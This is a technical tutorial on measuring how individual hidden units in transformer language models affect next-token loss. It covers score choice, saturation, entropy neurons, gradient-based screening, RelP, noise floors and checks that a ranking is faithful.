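Probability is the better choice when the question is how often the model would produce a token, or when several tokens would be correct. Unlike logits, the probabilities of separate tokens can be meaningfully added. For prompts that any sufficiently late year would complete correctly, *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the admissible two-digit endings and subtracts the total for the others. After "The parents", one could likewise add up the probabilities of "are", "have" and every other plural verb.

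The margin suits questions about a single distinction, such as "are" versus "is". Adding the same amount to both logits doesn't change it, and it remains sensitive however high the predicted token's probability is. Its weakness, shown in the third row of the table, is that a unit can shift most of the probability to a token outside the pair without changing the margin. The experimenter also has to choose the alternative token before looking at the results, because a different choice can change the ranking of the units.

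KL divergence detects any change in the distribution, including one confined to the rival tokens, and can be calculated without knowing the true token. This makes it the natural choice for testing whether a modified model still behaves like the original. But it is never negative, so it cannot show whether a unit helped or hurt the true token. KL divergence equals the average effect over the vocabulary, with each token treated in turn as the true one and weighted by its probability under the original model.

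### When smaller logit changes do more

Ranking units by how far they move the logits overall, instead of by the change in loss, can put them in the wrong order, as Xu (2026) found in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*.

The unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream into logits, amplifies some directions of the stream much more than others. Xu replaced the stream's component along the 5% of directions that the matrix amplifies least with that component's average over other documents. For comparison, Xu made changes of the same length along random directions. Xu tested ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, with up to 8 billion parameters. In every one, changes along the least-amplified directions moved the logits less than the random changes did, but on average changed both the KL divergence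 and the log-loss several times as much.

The reason is the weighting by probability. With V tokens in the vocabulary, and δᵢ and δⱼ the changes in two tokens' logits,

logit distance = (1/V) · sum over pairs of (δᵢ − δⱼ)²

KL ≈ ½ · sum over pairs of pᵢpⱼ(δᵢ − δⱼ)²

The logit distance counts every pair of tokens equally, and almost every pair contains an implausible token. The KL divergence depends on the few plausible tokens. In Xu's example, "She poured the milk into the", a model might be split evenly between "cup" and "glass". Slightly raising one's logit and lowering the other's by the same amount changes the prediction a good deal. The same change to two implausible tokens moves the logits just as far but hardly affects the prediction. Directions that the unembedding barely amplifies account for a large share of the difference between the leading candidates.

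This result holds on average, but the total change in prediction exceeded that of the random changes in only 47% to 68% of documents, depending on the model, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss. Xu also changed the final stream itself, not single hidden units. Still, the result is a good reason to measure a unit's effect on the loss before discarding it for moving the logits too little.

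### The true token or the model's own choice

Measuring the loss on the true token instead of the model's top token matters only when the model is wrong, and the two losses can then change in opposite directions. For example, the text after "The parents" might continue with "have" when the model gives "are" the highest probability. Zeroing unit A raises the loss on "are" by 0.454 nats and lowers the loss on "have" by 0.546 nats, so unit A made the model's top token more likely and the true token less likely.

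The score should use the top token, as Shilov and colleagues did, to explain why the model preferred "are", and the true token to explain why it gave the actual text so little probability. Both scores come from the same run, so a report on a wrong prediction can include both without another run. The effect on the top token minus the effect on the true token is the fall in the margin between them. Here, removing unit A lowers "are" relative to "have" by 0.454 + 0.546, or exactly 1.

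If the model is confidently wrong, the top token supplies nearly all of the softmax denominator, so the change in the true token's loss is close to the change in the gap between the two tokens' logits. A unit can then score as harmful only because it raises the wrong token's logit. But a low probability on the true token does not always mean that the model made a mistake. After "My favourite colour is", several words are reasonable, and the text contains only one of them.

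The token being scored has to be the top token from the unmodified run, and it has to stay the same after the intervention. Otherwise the experimenter could compare the probability of "are" before the intervention with that of "have" after it. Recording only whether the top token changes is a poor substitute, because intervening on a unit can greatly reduce that token's probability while leaving it the most likely.

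### Saturation

As in the earlier three-unit example, the log-loss changes less with the true token's log-odds as the token's probability approaches 1. The table shows how much the log-loss rises when the log-odds fall by 1 from different starting points.

| Probability before | Loss before | Loss after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 5.599 | 0.994 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.313 | 0.620 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.264 | 0.159 |
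| 0.99 | 0.0101 | 0.0271 | 0.0170 |
| 0.9999 | 0.00010 | 0.00027 | 0.00017 |

The same drop in the log-odds raises the log-loss about 3,600 times as much at even odds as at a probability of 0.9999. For small changes, the log-loss changes by about 1 − p times the change in log-odds, so it becomes insensitive only when the model is confident and right. Harmful units are even harder to detect there, because removing one cannot lower the loss by more than its current value, which is 0.0001 nats in the last row.

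Gradient-based scores have the same problem. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, score each context word by how much the log-probability of the next word falls when that word's contribution is removed. They point out that the gradient of the log-probability approaches zero as the probability approaches 1, so scores based on it understate the importance of every context word. An intervention avoids this problem only if it is large enough to bring the probability down. When the probability is 0.9999, lowering the log-odds by 10 raises the log-loss by 1.16 nats, but few single units have nearly that much influence.

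The simplest remedy is to score the log-odds. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of competing objectives in Llama 2, recommends this and gives the example of a probability that rises from 99% to 99.9999%. The log-probability changes by only 0.01 nats, while the log-odds change by 9.2. The log-odds equal the true token's logit minus the log of the summed exponentials of all the other logits, so they measure the true token's margin over all the alternatives combined. It is best to compute them directly from the logits, because a probability very close to 1 may round to exactly 1.

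When the model is nearly certain, however, the change in log-odds shows how strongly a unit suppresses alternatives that the model would almost never produce anyway. This helps explain how the model reached its answer but is much less useful for predicting whether its output would change.

Saturation is especially severe for the final answer of a model that reasons step by step. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, measured the loss on answer tokens in four models solving grade-school arithmetic problems. The losses were between 0.00009 and 0.0036 nats with the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) in the context, and 1.2 to 1.7 nats higher without it. The reasoning usually already states the answer, so the model only has to copy it.

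Mishra then ranked attention heads by how much replacing each head's output with its average raised the loss on the answer tokens. In each of the two models trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model, a single head accounted for at least 97% of the total importance, and the order of the remaining heads was close to arbitrary. In all four models, the ranking had almost no correlation with a ranking based on answers given without the reasoning, and correlated only weakly with one based on the reasoning tokens.

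To see whether this mattered, Mishra deleted the lowest-ranked heads, 40 or 44 of the 336 in the two smaller models. Using the answer-token ranking instead of the reasoning-token ranking lowered accuracy by 27.6 percentage points in one model and 32.2 in the other, averaged over five repetitions. The original accuracies were 63% and 74%. In the two larger models, with three repetitions each, the estimated reductions were −1.1 and +20.5 points, both too uncertain to show whether the choice of ranking lowered accuracy.

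Saturation probably does not explain the whole loss of accuracy. Mishra also ranked heads using answer tokens with the reasoning removed, where the loss was well above 1 nat. In the smaller models, deleting heads by this ranking worked just as badly. The heads that matter for stating an answer may differ from those that matter for working it out. These rankings also use the average effects of whole heads, and Mishra found single neurons even harder to rank. For a single prediction, it makes sense to score the token at which the answer first appears in the reasoning, because scoring the final answer may show only which units copied it.

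### Units that change only the model's confidence

Some units change the loss without favouring any token. They act through the final normalisation, which rescales the residual stream just before the unembedding. If a unit adds a long vector in directions that the unembedding maps to almost zero, it hardly changes the logits directly. But it makes the stream larger, so the normalisation divides everything else in the stream by a larger number. The differences between logits shrink and the probabilities become more even.

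Suppose the logits 3, 2 and 1 after "The parents" include the effect of such a unit, and removing it doubles them to 6, 4 and 2. This change is unrealistically large, but it makes the pattern easy to see.

| If the true token is | Loss with the unit | Loss without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "are" | 0.408 | 0.143 | −0.265 |
| "have" | 1.408 | 2.143 | +0.735 |
| "is" | 2.408 | 4.143 | +1.735 |

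The unit does the same thing in each row, but it counts as harmful if the model's first choice is correct and as helpful if it is not. More generally, slightly widening all the differences between the logits lowers the loss if the true token's logit is above the probability-weighted average of the logits, which is 2.58 here, and raises it otherwise. So a positive effect does not show that a unit promotes the true token.

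Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, worked out this mechanism by studying one neuron in the last layer of a GPT-2 medium model. Its output vector was among the longest in the model, yet its direct effect on the logits was the most uniform of any neuron. When they fixed its activation at higher values, the normalisation scale rose sharply and the distribution became more even, while the rank of the true token hardly changed. The loss rose if the model had been too unsure and fell if it had been too sure. They called it an entropy neuron, because entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. They also found a neuron with a nearly opposite output vector that made the model more confident.

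Those experiments forced the activation to chosen values. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead examined what such neurons do on ordinary text, and found them in models as large as Llama 2 7B. One in GPT-2 small slightly raised the loss when the model was right and prevented large losses when it was confidently wrong. Its effect was particularly strong on repeated text, where limiting its activation cut the entropy by up to 70%. *INTRYGUE* (2026) points out that this evidence covers only exact repeats and short repeated phrases, so the neurons may play a different role in other text.

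Stolfo and colleagues also described token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to its log frequency. These neurons change the model's confidence through the logits rather than the normalisation scale.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct confirmation of the normalisation mechanism. They retrained GPT-2 models to work without normalisation. Replacing any of three entropy neurons with its average raised the loss in the original GPT-2 medium but had no effect in the version without normalisation. The extra training alone weakened these neurons but did not disable them.

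Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, found that entropy neurons in Llama 3 8B have relatively short output vectors, so a long vector does not reliably identify one. They also found that ablating these neurons sometimes changes the answer. When they ablated twelve neurons in Phi-1.5, a small model, its answer after the false statement "Kentucky's official language is Japanese" switched from "English" to "Japanese". Such switches from a known fact to the false statement were rare, at 0.4% of cases compared with 0.2% for random neurons. Rescaling the logits alone cannot change their order, apart from the effect of any constant terms, so these neurons probably also act on particular tokens.

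Xu's result makes that plausible. The weakly amplified directions Xu studied are the ones entropy neurons write to, and they affected the prediction even with the normalisation scale held fixed. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons before and after a model's later training stages, so they do not explain why those stages change its confidence.

### Telling a confidence unit from one that promotes the true token

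Stolfo and colleagues' test for a unit in the last MLP takes one extra calculation. The experimenter records the final normalisation scale in the unmodified run, ablates the unit as usual, and then calculates the loss again with the scale held at its recorded value. Suppose ablation ordinarily has an effect of 0.30 nats. If the effect drops to 0.02 with the scale fixed, the unit acted almost entirely on confidence, whereas if it stays at 0.29, the unit acted on particular tokens. Fixing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, but it removed most of the effect for some entropy neurons.

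Stolfo and colleagues averaged absolute changes in loss over many tokens and reported the share due to the scale. On a single prediction, the effect through the scale and the ordinary effect can have opposite signs, or the ordinary effect can be near zero, so reporting both effects is more informative than reporting their ratio. Larger components can also depend on the scale. For attention heads in GPT-2 small, Baroni and colleagues found that assuming a fixed scale gave errors about half the size of the average direct effect on the true token's logit.

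An effect that remains when the scale is held fixed could still come from suppressing a rival token, as with unit B, or from favouring common words. The changes in the margins between the leading tokens distinguish these cases. Zeroing unit A lowers the margins of "are" over "have" and over "is" by 1 each and doesn't change the margin between "have" and "is", so the unit promoted "are". Zeroing the confidence unit doubles all three margins. Zeroing a unit that suppressed one rival changes only the margins that involve that rival. For a token frequency neuron, the changes depend on how common the words are.

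Margins are also the better guide for units in earlier layers, where holding the final scale fixed can mislead. An early unit may change the model's confidence by activating an entropy neuron in a later layer. In GPT-2 small, for example, Stolfo and colleagues found that disabling attention heads that detect repeated text lowered the activation of an entropy neuron in the last layer. Holding the final scale fixed would remove such a component's influence on confidence from the measurement.

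## Running the procedure and ranking the units

After choosing a reference value and a score, the experimenter changes one activation, recomputes the prediction, records the effect, and moves on to the next unit. The experimenter still has to decide which activations to change, how to avoid testing every one, and how large an effect must be to count.

### The steps

1. Run the model on the unmodified text. Store the activations, the residual stream after each layer, and the log-loss on the true token.
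2. Choose the layers and token positions to test, and find the reference value for each unit.
3. Fill a batch with copies of the stored state at one layer. Replace a different unit's activation in each copy, but leave one copy unmodified.
4. Run the later layers on the whole batch, so that the model recomputes everything that depends on the changed activation.
5. Subtract the unmodified copy's log-loss from that of every other copy. Each difference is one unit's effect.
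6. Repeat until every chosen unit has an effect, then sort the units by it.

The unmodified copy in each batch corrects for rounding error. Computers add numbers with limited precision, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and the software may use a different order for a single text than for a batch of 64. The same text might then have a log-loss of 0.4079 when run alone and 0.4083 in the batch. Subtracting 0.4079 would add a spurious 0.0004 nats to every effect in that batch. Using the unmodified copy's loss instead removes most of this error.

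Holding the later layers at their stored values in step 4 would measure only the unit's direct effect on the logits.

It helps to store each unit's layer, position, original activation and reference value along with its effect. An effect of zero is uninformative if the activation already equalled the reference value, but informative if the intervention changed the activation a lot.

### Which positions to change

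A transformer computes the next-token logits from the residual stream at the last position. Hidden units at earlier positions can affect the prediction only if attention in a later layer carries their influence forward. Units in the last layer therefore affect the prediction only at the last position and need to be tested only there.

In other layers, changing a unit only at the last position can miss much of its effect. Arora and colleagues give average attribution scores by position for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb has to agree with "secretaries". In Llama 3.1 8B, neuron 12056 in layer 19 scored 0.151 at "secretaries", 0.037 at "near" and 0.091 at "cars", the last position. Testing only the last position would miss about two thirds of this neuron's total score. Neurons in the middle layers had most of the highest scores at "secretaries", and neurons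 in the last few layers had the highest scores at "cars".

*Latent Feature Attribution*, a worked example in the documentation of the LXT software library, shows a similar pattern. A small Llama model predicts "dogs" after "I have 5 cats and 3 dogs. My cats love to play with my". In the first layers, the earlier tokens for "cats" and "dogs" contribute to the prediction, but in the later layers almost all the contribution comes from the last token. The example covers only one prompt, and its scores are for the whole residual stream, not for hidden units.

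Testing only the last position is a reasonable way to find which units turned the available information into a prediction. To find where that information came from, the experimenter must also test earlier positions. A compromise is to change a unit at every position in the same run. This takes one run per unit, but it does not show which position mattered, and a unit that helps at one position and hurts at another may appear to have no effect.

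In a recurrent network, the position of the flip determines what the experiment tests. Flipping a unit with value h in the top layer's last state changes each logit by −2h times the unit's fixed weight for that logit, so it tests only how the output uses the unit. Flipping the same unit several steps earlier also tests whether the network preserves the change.

Suppose a unit's next value is tanh(w × its current value), with no other input, and its current value is 0.9. If w is 2, the next value is 0.947, or −0.947 after a flip, so the reversal persists. If w is 0.1, the next value is 0.090 or −0.090, and one step later the difference almost disappears. To test whether a cell like the one Karpathy and colleagues observed stores the information that a quotation is open, the experimenter should flip it well before the closing mark and measure the loss on that mark. Repeating the flip at several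 distances from the mark shows how long the change lasts.

### What an exhaustive pass costs

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 hidden units at each position, so testing all of them at one position takes 458,752 runs. Each run can reuse the results from the layers before the changed unit. Changing a unit in the first layer requires recomputing the 31 later layers, while changing one in the last layer requires recomputing none, so the average is 15.5 layers. If the change is at the last position, each run also processes only one token. The total is then equivalent to about 220,000 complete single-token passes, plus an unembedding for each run. This is roughly the computation needed to read a 220,000-token text, which is practical for one prediction but not for thousands.

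Testing every position of a 20-token text requires about 9.2 million runs. Most of these runs also require more computation, because a change at an early position can affect every later one. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a 1,024-token text.

Testing every pair of hidden units is impractical, even at a single position. Llama 3.1 8B has about 10¹¹ pairs, so if testing all the units individually took one minute in total, testing all the pairs would take more than five months.

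### Estimating every effect from one gradient

A gradient score avoids separate runs by assuming that the loss changes linearly with the activation, so it keeps only the first-order part of the earlier formulas. If the loss has slope g at the actual activation a, replacing a with r changes the loss by about (r − a)g. The score is therefore −ag for zeroing, −2ag for flipping and −(a − μ)g for mean ablation.

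One backward pass, the calculation normally used in training, gives g for every unit at every position. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced this shortcut to estimate the effects of replacing activations with their values on a second text. Measuring those effects takes a forward pass for each activation, but estimating them all takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Zeroing and flipping need no second text, so estimating their effects takes only one forward pass and one backward pass.

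The three-unit model used earlier to compare zeroing with flipping shows how accurate these estimates are. The true token's probability was 0.88, so the loss falls by 0.119 nats for each unit increase in its log-odds.

| Unit | Contribution to log-odds | Zeroing: estimated | Zeroing: measured | Flipping: estimated | Flipping: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.5 | 0.179 | 0.347 | 0.358 | 1.186 |
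| 2 | +1.0 | 0.119 | 0.186 | 0.238 | 0.566 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.060 | −0.048 | −0.119 | −0.078 |

The estimates rank the units correctly, but they are too small for the helpful units and too large for the harmful one. Because of this, ranking units by absolute value can give the wrong order. For example, at the same starting log-odds of 2, a unit that contributes −0.8 has a gradient score of −0.095 for zeroing, and a unit that contributes +0.7 has a score of 0.083. The measured effects are −0.068 and 0.114, so the second unit has the larger effect.

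The gradient rankings for zeroing and flipping are always identical, so only measured effects can show whether flipping would change the order.

The straight-line assumption seems to hold for most neurons. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, shifted randomly chosen neurons by up to 2 in either direction and recorded the probability of the correct answer to factual questions. They called a neuron linear if the correlation between the shift and the change in probability was at least 0.95. By this standard, 94% of the tested neurons were linear in Llama 2 7B, 97% in the 13B model and 92% in the 70B model.

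This is weaker support for gradient scores than it appears. Zhao and colleagues measured probability rather than log-loss, and most randomly chosen neurons have effects too small to reveal much curvature, whereas a ranking has to get the few with large effects right. A correlation of 0.95 also allows a good deal of curvature. For example, x² has a correlation of 0.97 with x between 0 and 1, but its slope at 0 is zero, so a gradient taken there would predict no change.

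Zhao and colleagues also found that the gradient matched the size of a neuron's measured slope but often had the opposite sign. They corrected this by multiplying the gradient by the sign of the activation. For very small changes, the gradient and the measured slope are equal by definition, so the mismatch probably comes from how they defined a shift. They may, for example, have counted a move away from zero as positive even for negative activations. Such sign mistakes are easy to make, but the experimenter can catch them by multiplying a few activations by 0.99 and checking that each effect is close to −0.01ag.

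### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients allow for curvature by using the slope at several points between the reference value and the actual activation. For a single unit and zero ablation with ten steps, the method works as follows:

1. Set the activation to 0.1a, then 0.2a, and so on up to a.
2. Compute the slope of the log-loss at each of these values.
3. Average the ten slopes and multiply by −a.

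For unit 1 in the example, this gives 0.328, much closer to the measured 0.347 than the gradient score of 0.179. More steps would bring it closer still, because the integral of a slope is the total change. But ten backward passes for one unit take more compute than measuring its effect directly.

The method saves time only if the experimenter moves many units together, and each score is then a unit's share of their joint effect. Moving all three units from zero to their actual values raises the log-odds from 0 to 2. The loss falls by 0.5 nats per unit of log-odds at the start and by 0.119 at the end, with an average of 0.283. The scores are therefore 0.425, 0.283 and −0.142. They add up to 0.566, exactly the rise in loss from zeroing all three units at once, but none of them equals the rise from zeroing that unit alone.

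Researchers use the name "integrated gradients" for several different calculations. Arora and colleagues distinguish a version that varies the internal activations directly from versions that vary the input embeddings, which changes the activations in turn. Two papers that both report integrated gradients for hidden units may therefore contain scores that were calculated differently.

Integrated gradients are also slow. On Llama 2 7B, Zhao and colleagues needed 19.3 seconds on average for this method and 0.15 seconds for a plain gradient. The extra time does not always improve the result. Arora and colleagues used a benchmark that tests whether a method can find the connections between attention heads and MLPs that matter for a task. In Llama 3.1 8B, they report an average error of 0.08 for plain gradients, and 0.10 and 0.16 for two versions of integrated gradients.

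### RelP

RelP, short for relevance patching, changes the backward pass instead of repeating it. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, adapted it from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides a network's output among its inputs one layer at a time. In a Llama model, it has four steps:

1. Run the model forward as usual.
2. In the backward pass, treat three things as constants, fixed at their values from the forward run. These are the scale used in each normalisation, the attention weights (how much each position takes from each earlier one), and the factor σ(x) in Swish(x) = x · σ(x).
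3. Wherever a gated MLP multiplies two numbers, halve the gradient.
4. Multiply the resulting coefficient for each unit by r − a, as in an ordinary gradient score.

The halving prevents double counting. Suppose a gated unit multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6. Multiplying each number by its slope gives 2 × 3 = 6 and 3 × 2 = 6, a total of 12, although the product is 6. Halving gives each number a score of 3, for a total of 6. Without halving, the score would double every time a path went through a gated MLP.

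Jafari and colleagues compared RelP's estimates with measured effects on 100 pairs of sentences in which the model has to choose between two names. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for plain gradients. RelP improved the estimates less for attention outputs. The MLP test replaced the MLPs' outputs, which is a much larger change than replacing one hidden unit, and linear estimates are less accurate for large changes.

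Arora and colleagues tested RelP on hidden units, using the subject–verb sentences. About 200 neurons chosen by RelP were enough to reproduce Llama 3.1 8B's preference between the two verb forms almost perfectly, and removing them nearly eliminated the preference. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to do as well. This is good evidence that RelP selects useful groups of neurons, but neither study measured how well RelP predicts the effect of a single hidden unit on the log-loss.

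Because RelP holds the final normalisation scale constant, it can also miss confidence units, which act mainly by changing that scale. Their RelP scores should be close to zero even if their measured effects are large. A plain gradient includes the effect of changing the scale, and screening with both scores takes only one extra backward pass.

The scores also depend on which run supplies the gradient. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses gradients from the run on an altered text, because its scores estimate the effect of putting original activations back into that run. In the three-unit example, the slope with all units at zero is about four times the slope in the original run, so using it would raise unit 1's score from 0.179 to 0.75. Scores for restoring an activation should not be ranked together with scores for removing it.

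### Units that a gradient score misses

Measuring a unit's effect reveals when its gradient score is too high, but units whose scores are far too low are never measured. Kramár and colleagues therefore focused on important components with low scores, and in 2024 they described two causes of these low scores, both of which they observed in the Pythia models.

One cause is saturation inside the model. If attention already gives nearly all its weight to one token, small changes hardly affect the weights, so the slope is almost zero, but a large change might move the attention to another token. This mainly affects the queries and keys, the vectors that determine the attention weights. The remedy was to recompute the weights exactly and use the gradient only for what follows. A hidden unit's activation comes after its own nonlinearity, which makes its effect closer to linear, though it may still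 pass through saturated attention later.

The other cause, cancellation, does affect hidden units. Suppose zeroing a unit raises the loss by 1.00 nats directly but lowers it by 0.90 nats through a later layer, so the true effect is 0.10 nats. If the gradient gets the direct effect right but overestimates the later-layer effect by 10%, as 0.99 instead of 0.90, the score is 0.01, a tenth of the true effect.

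To find such units, Kramár and colleagues repeated the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averaged the absolute scores. In a model with 32 layers, this unit would score 1.00 when the layer responsible for the cancellation is blocked, 0 when the unit's own layer is blocked, and 0.01 when any of the other 30 is blocked. Their formula divides the total by 31, which gives 0.042. That is still too low, but it is four times the original score and may be enough to get the unit measured.

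In Pythia 12B, on a prompt about which country Barcelona is in, this correction greatly improved the ranks of the neurons that the plain gradient had missed most badly. Kramár and colleagues recommend it for single pairs of prompts but not for averages over many pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. The extra backward passes are therefore most worthwhile when attributing a single prediction.

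They also devised a way to estimate how large an effect the screening might have missed. The method replaces the activations of many random subsets of units, then compares the average effect of the subsets that include a given unit with the average effect of those that don't. A statistical test turns these differences into an upper limit on the largest missed effect. The limit is reliable only if the effect of replacing several units together is roughly the sum of their separate effects.

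### Which gradient score to screen with

Shilov and colleagues compared eight scores by using each one to search Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons that work together. For each of about a million prompts, they took the five highest-scoring neurons in every layer. They grouped neurons that often appeared together, then tested the groups on 852,263 prompts.

Coverage is the percentage of prompts for which at least one group of neurons passes three tests in the same set of layers. Zeroing the group must change the prediction substantially (a KL divergence of at least 0.7), and so must zeroing all the MLP neurons in those layers. Zeroing all of those neurons except the group must leave the prediction nearly the same (a KL divergence of at most 0.2). In all three tests, a few neurons that matter on a large share of prompts are not zeroed. The table gives the coverage of up to 10,000 groups per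 score.

| Score | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient for the model's top token | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient for the top token | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient for the next token in the text | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient for the margin between the top two tokens | 8.74% |
| Gradient for the top token alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of the neuron's output vector | 2.74% |
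| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Groups from the first row, with neurons shuffled between them | 2.91% |

The clearest result is that the activation-only scores had low coverage, no better than that of shuffled groups, so a large activation is not evidence that a neuron mattered to the prediction. The gradient alone did better, but it ignores how far the intervention would move the activation. The shuffled groups were a demanding control because they kept each group's size and layers and used each neuron equally often.

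The differences among the four combined scores are harder to interpret. The tests compare the new prediction with the model's original one, which favours a score based on the model's top token over one based on the true next token in the text. The gradient should still be taken for the true token when the question is about that token. Coverage also depends on how the neurons were grouped, so it does not measure how accurately a score ranks the units behind one prediction.

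A smaller test by Shilov and colleagues is closer to that question. Earlier research had used a different method to identify 28 neurons in layer 18 that help Llama 3.1 8B with addition. When the neurons in that layer were ranked by average activation × gradient on addition prompts, the top 40 included 17 of those 28. Forty neurons chosen at random from the layer's 14,336 would be unlikely to include any of them.

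### Screening first, then measuring

The sensible procedure is to compute gradient scores for all units and positions, then measure the exact effects of those with the largest absolute scores. Kramár and colleagues used the same two stages and found that a plain gradient worked well for single neurons, whose effects are closer to linear than those of larger components. For Llama 3.1 8B, measuring 2,000 candidates at the last position takes less than half a percent of the runs needed to measure every unit there. The published ranking should use only measured effects, because estimates for the remaining units would be on a different scale.

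If the candidates with the lowest scores still have sizeable measured effects, the list is too short and the experimenter should extend it. To check whether the screening missed important units, the experimenter can run one exhaustive pass at the last position, for one prediction of the kind under study, and count how many of the units with the largest effects the screening found. This is more informative than testing a random sample of the remaining units. If none of 1,000 random units has a large effect, up to 0.3% of the rest could still have one, at 95% confidence, which is about 1,400 units in this model.

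### Signs, cut-offs and ties

Helping and opposing units should go in separate lists. Zhao and colleagues estimated that raising a neuron's activation makes the correct answer more likely for 46.0% of neurons in Llama 2 7B and less likely for 45.9%, so opposing units are probably about as common as helping ones. Ranking by absolute value mixes the two kinds together. It also pushes opposing units down the list when the model is confident and right, because of saturation. Kramár and colleagues used absolute values because they wanted to find every important component, which justifies using absolute values for screening but not for reporting.

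The cut-off also affects which units appear. Shilov and colleagues took the top five units in each of 30 layers, which always gives 150 units. This includes weak units from layers that hardly matter and leaves out the sixth unit in a layer that matters a great deal. Arora and colleagues instead kept the units whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of the total they were explaining, the sum of the five highest logits. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, this left 257 neurons. The number of units kept under this rule varies with the prediction, but the rule excludes every opposing unit because their scores are negative.

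For measured effects, a threshold in nats is easier to interpret because it corresponds to the same ratio of probabilities for any model or text. The experimenter should choose the threshold before seeing the list, to avoid placing it just below an interesting unit.

Some units rank highly on almost every text. Shilov and colleagues set aside 17 neurons that were among the top five in their layer on more than 20% of prompts, and Arora and colleagues excluded 12 by hand. In a ranking for one prediction, it is better to keep such units and mark them, because the prediction may depend on them even though they are not specific to this text.

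Many units will have an effect of exactly zero, such as ReLU units that were already inactive before ablation. Others will have effects that differ by less than the rounding error. In both cases, the units should share a rank. If a tie crosses the cut-off, the experimenter should include all the tied units or none of them.

### Estimating the noise floor

Rounding alone can change the log-loss, and the size of that change is the noise floor. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps about eight significant binary digits. Between 16 and 32, it can represent only multiples of 0.125, so a logit of 20 cannot change by less than that. Calculating the unembedding and the log-loss in 32-bit precision avoids this coarse rounding at the final step, because the spacing between values near 20 falls to about 0.000002. Converting the logits to 32-bit after they have been rounded does not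 recover the lost digits.

Running the same text twice is a poor way to measure rounding noise. If the software performs the same operations in the same order, both runs have the same rounding errors and the difference is exactly zero. An intervention, however, changes the numbers in later layers and so produces new rounding errors there.

A sham change reproduces this without a meaningful intervention:

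1. Pick several hundred units with very small gradient scores, spread over the layers under test.
2. Move each activation to the next value that the number format can represent, one unit per run.
3. Recompute everything downstream and record the effect, exactly as for a real intervention.
4. Use a high percentile of the absolute effects as the noise floor.

The gradient scores have to be small because one step in bfloat16 can be as much as 0.8% of the activation. For a unit with a gradient score of 0.3 nats, that step alone would change the loss by about 0.002 nats, which is a real effect, not noise. Calculating the floor separately for early and late layers is also useful, since a change in an early layer goes through more operations.

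The right percentile depends on how many units the experimenter tests. With the 99th percentile as the floor, about 4,600 of Llama's 458,752 units would exceed it even if none had a real effect. Testing every unit therefore requires either a much higher floor or remeasuring, in 32-bit precision, each unit that exceeds the original floor.

### Checking that the ranking repeats

The simplest check is to measure the candidates again with the units in a different order, a different batch size and, if possible, higher precision. The two rankings should agree except where neighbouring effects differ by less than the noise. If the effects of three units are 0.310, 0.305 and 0.120 nats and the noise floor is 0.01 nats, the first two may change places, but the third should stay third.

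The overlap between the two top-20 lists is a more useful summary of this agreement than a correlation over all the units, which mostly depends on thousands of units with effects near zero. Two random lists of 20 from 458,752 units would share 0.0009 units on average, so even one shared unit beats chance without showing that the lists agree closely. When only the numerical details have changed, nearly all of the 20 units should reappear.

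Mean ablation and resampling need a further check because their results depend on the comparison texts. The experimenter can split those texts in half, calculate reference values from each half, and rank the units with each set of values. If a unit is near the top of only one ranking, its position there depends partly on the choice of texts. The experimenter can show this uncertainty by reporting a range of ranks for each unit, such as "between fourth and ninth".

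After the first two checks have shown whether the ranking for one prediction is stable, rewording the text shows how far that ranking extends to similar predictions. If a unit drops out of the top 20 after a small change in wording, the original measurement may still be correct, because the model may have used different units for the new text.

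## Testing whether the ranking is faithful

If zeroing a unit raises the loss by 0.30 nats, no later test can overturn that result for the same model, text and replacement value. But the measurements alone don't justify reading the ranking as an account of the prediction, as people usually do, because the experimenter changed one unit at a time while all the others kept running. Two units near the top may pass the same signal from one to the other, so that removing both does no more damage than removing one. A thousand units near the bottom with effects of 0.001 nats each may together matter more than the top unit.

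When we use a ranking as an explanation, we therefore also claim that its top units are jointly necessary for the prediction, that they are sufficient for it, and that the low-ranked units are not needed. Each claim implies a particular result when the experimenter changes many units at once.

### Removing units in order

1. Remove units from the top down. Ablate the first unit, then the first two, then the first three, and plot the loss against the number removed. If the top units are necessary, the loss rises early.
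2. Keep only the top k units and ablate all the other tested units. If the top units are sufficient, the loss is close to its original value even when k is small.
3. Remove units from the bottom up. If the low-ranked units are dispensable, the loss stays flat until few units remain.

The three-unit model from earlier shows what the curves look like. Its units contribute 1.5, 1.0 and −0.5 to the true token's log-odds.

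| Units set to zero | Log-odds | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.5 | 0.974 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.079 |
| 3 and 2 | 1.5 | 0.201 |
| All | 0.0 | 0.693 |

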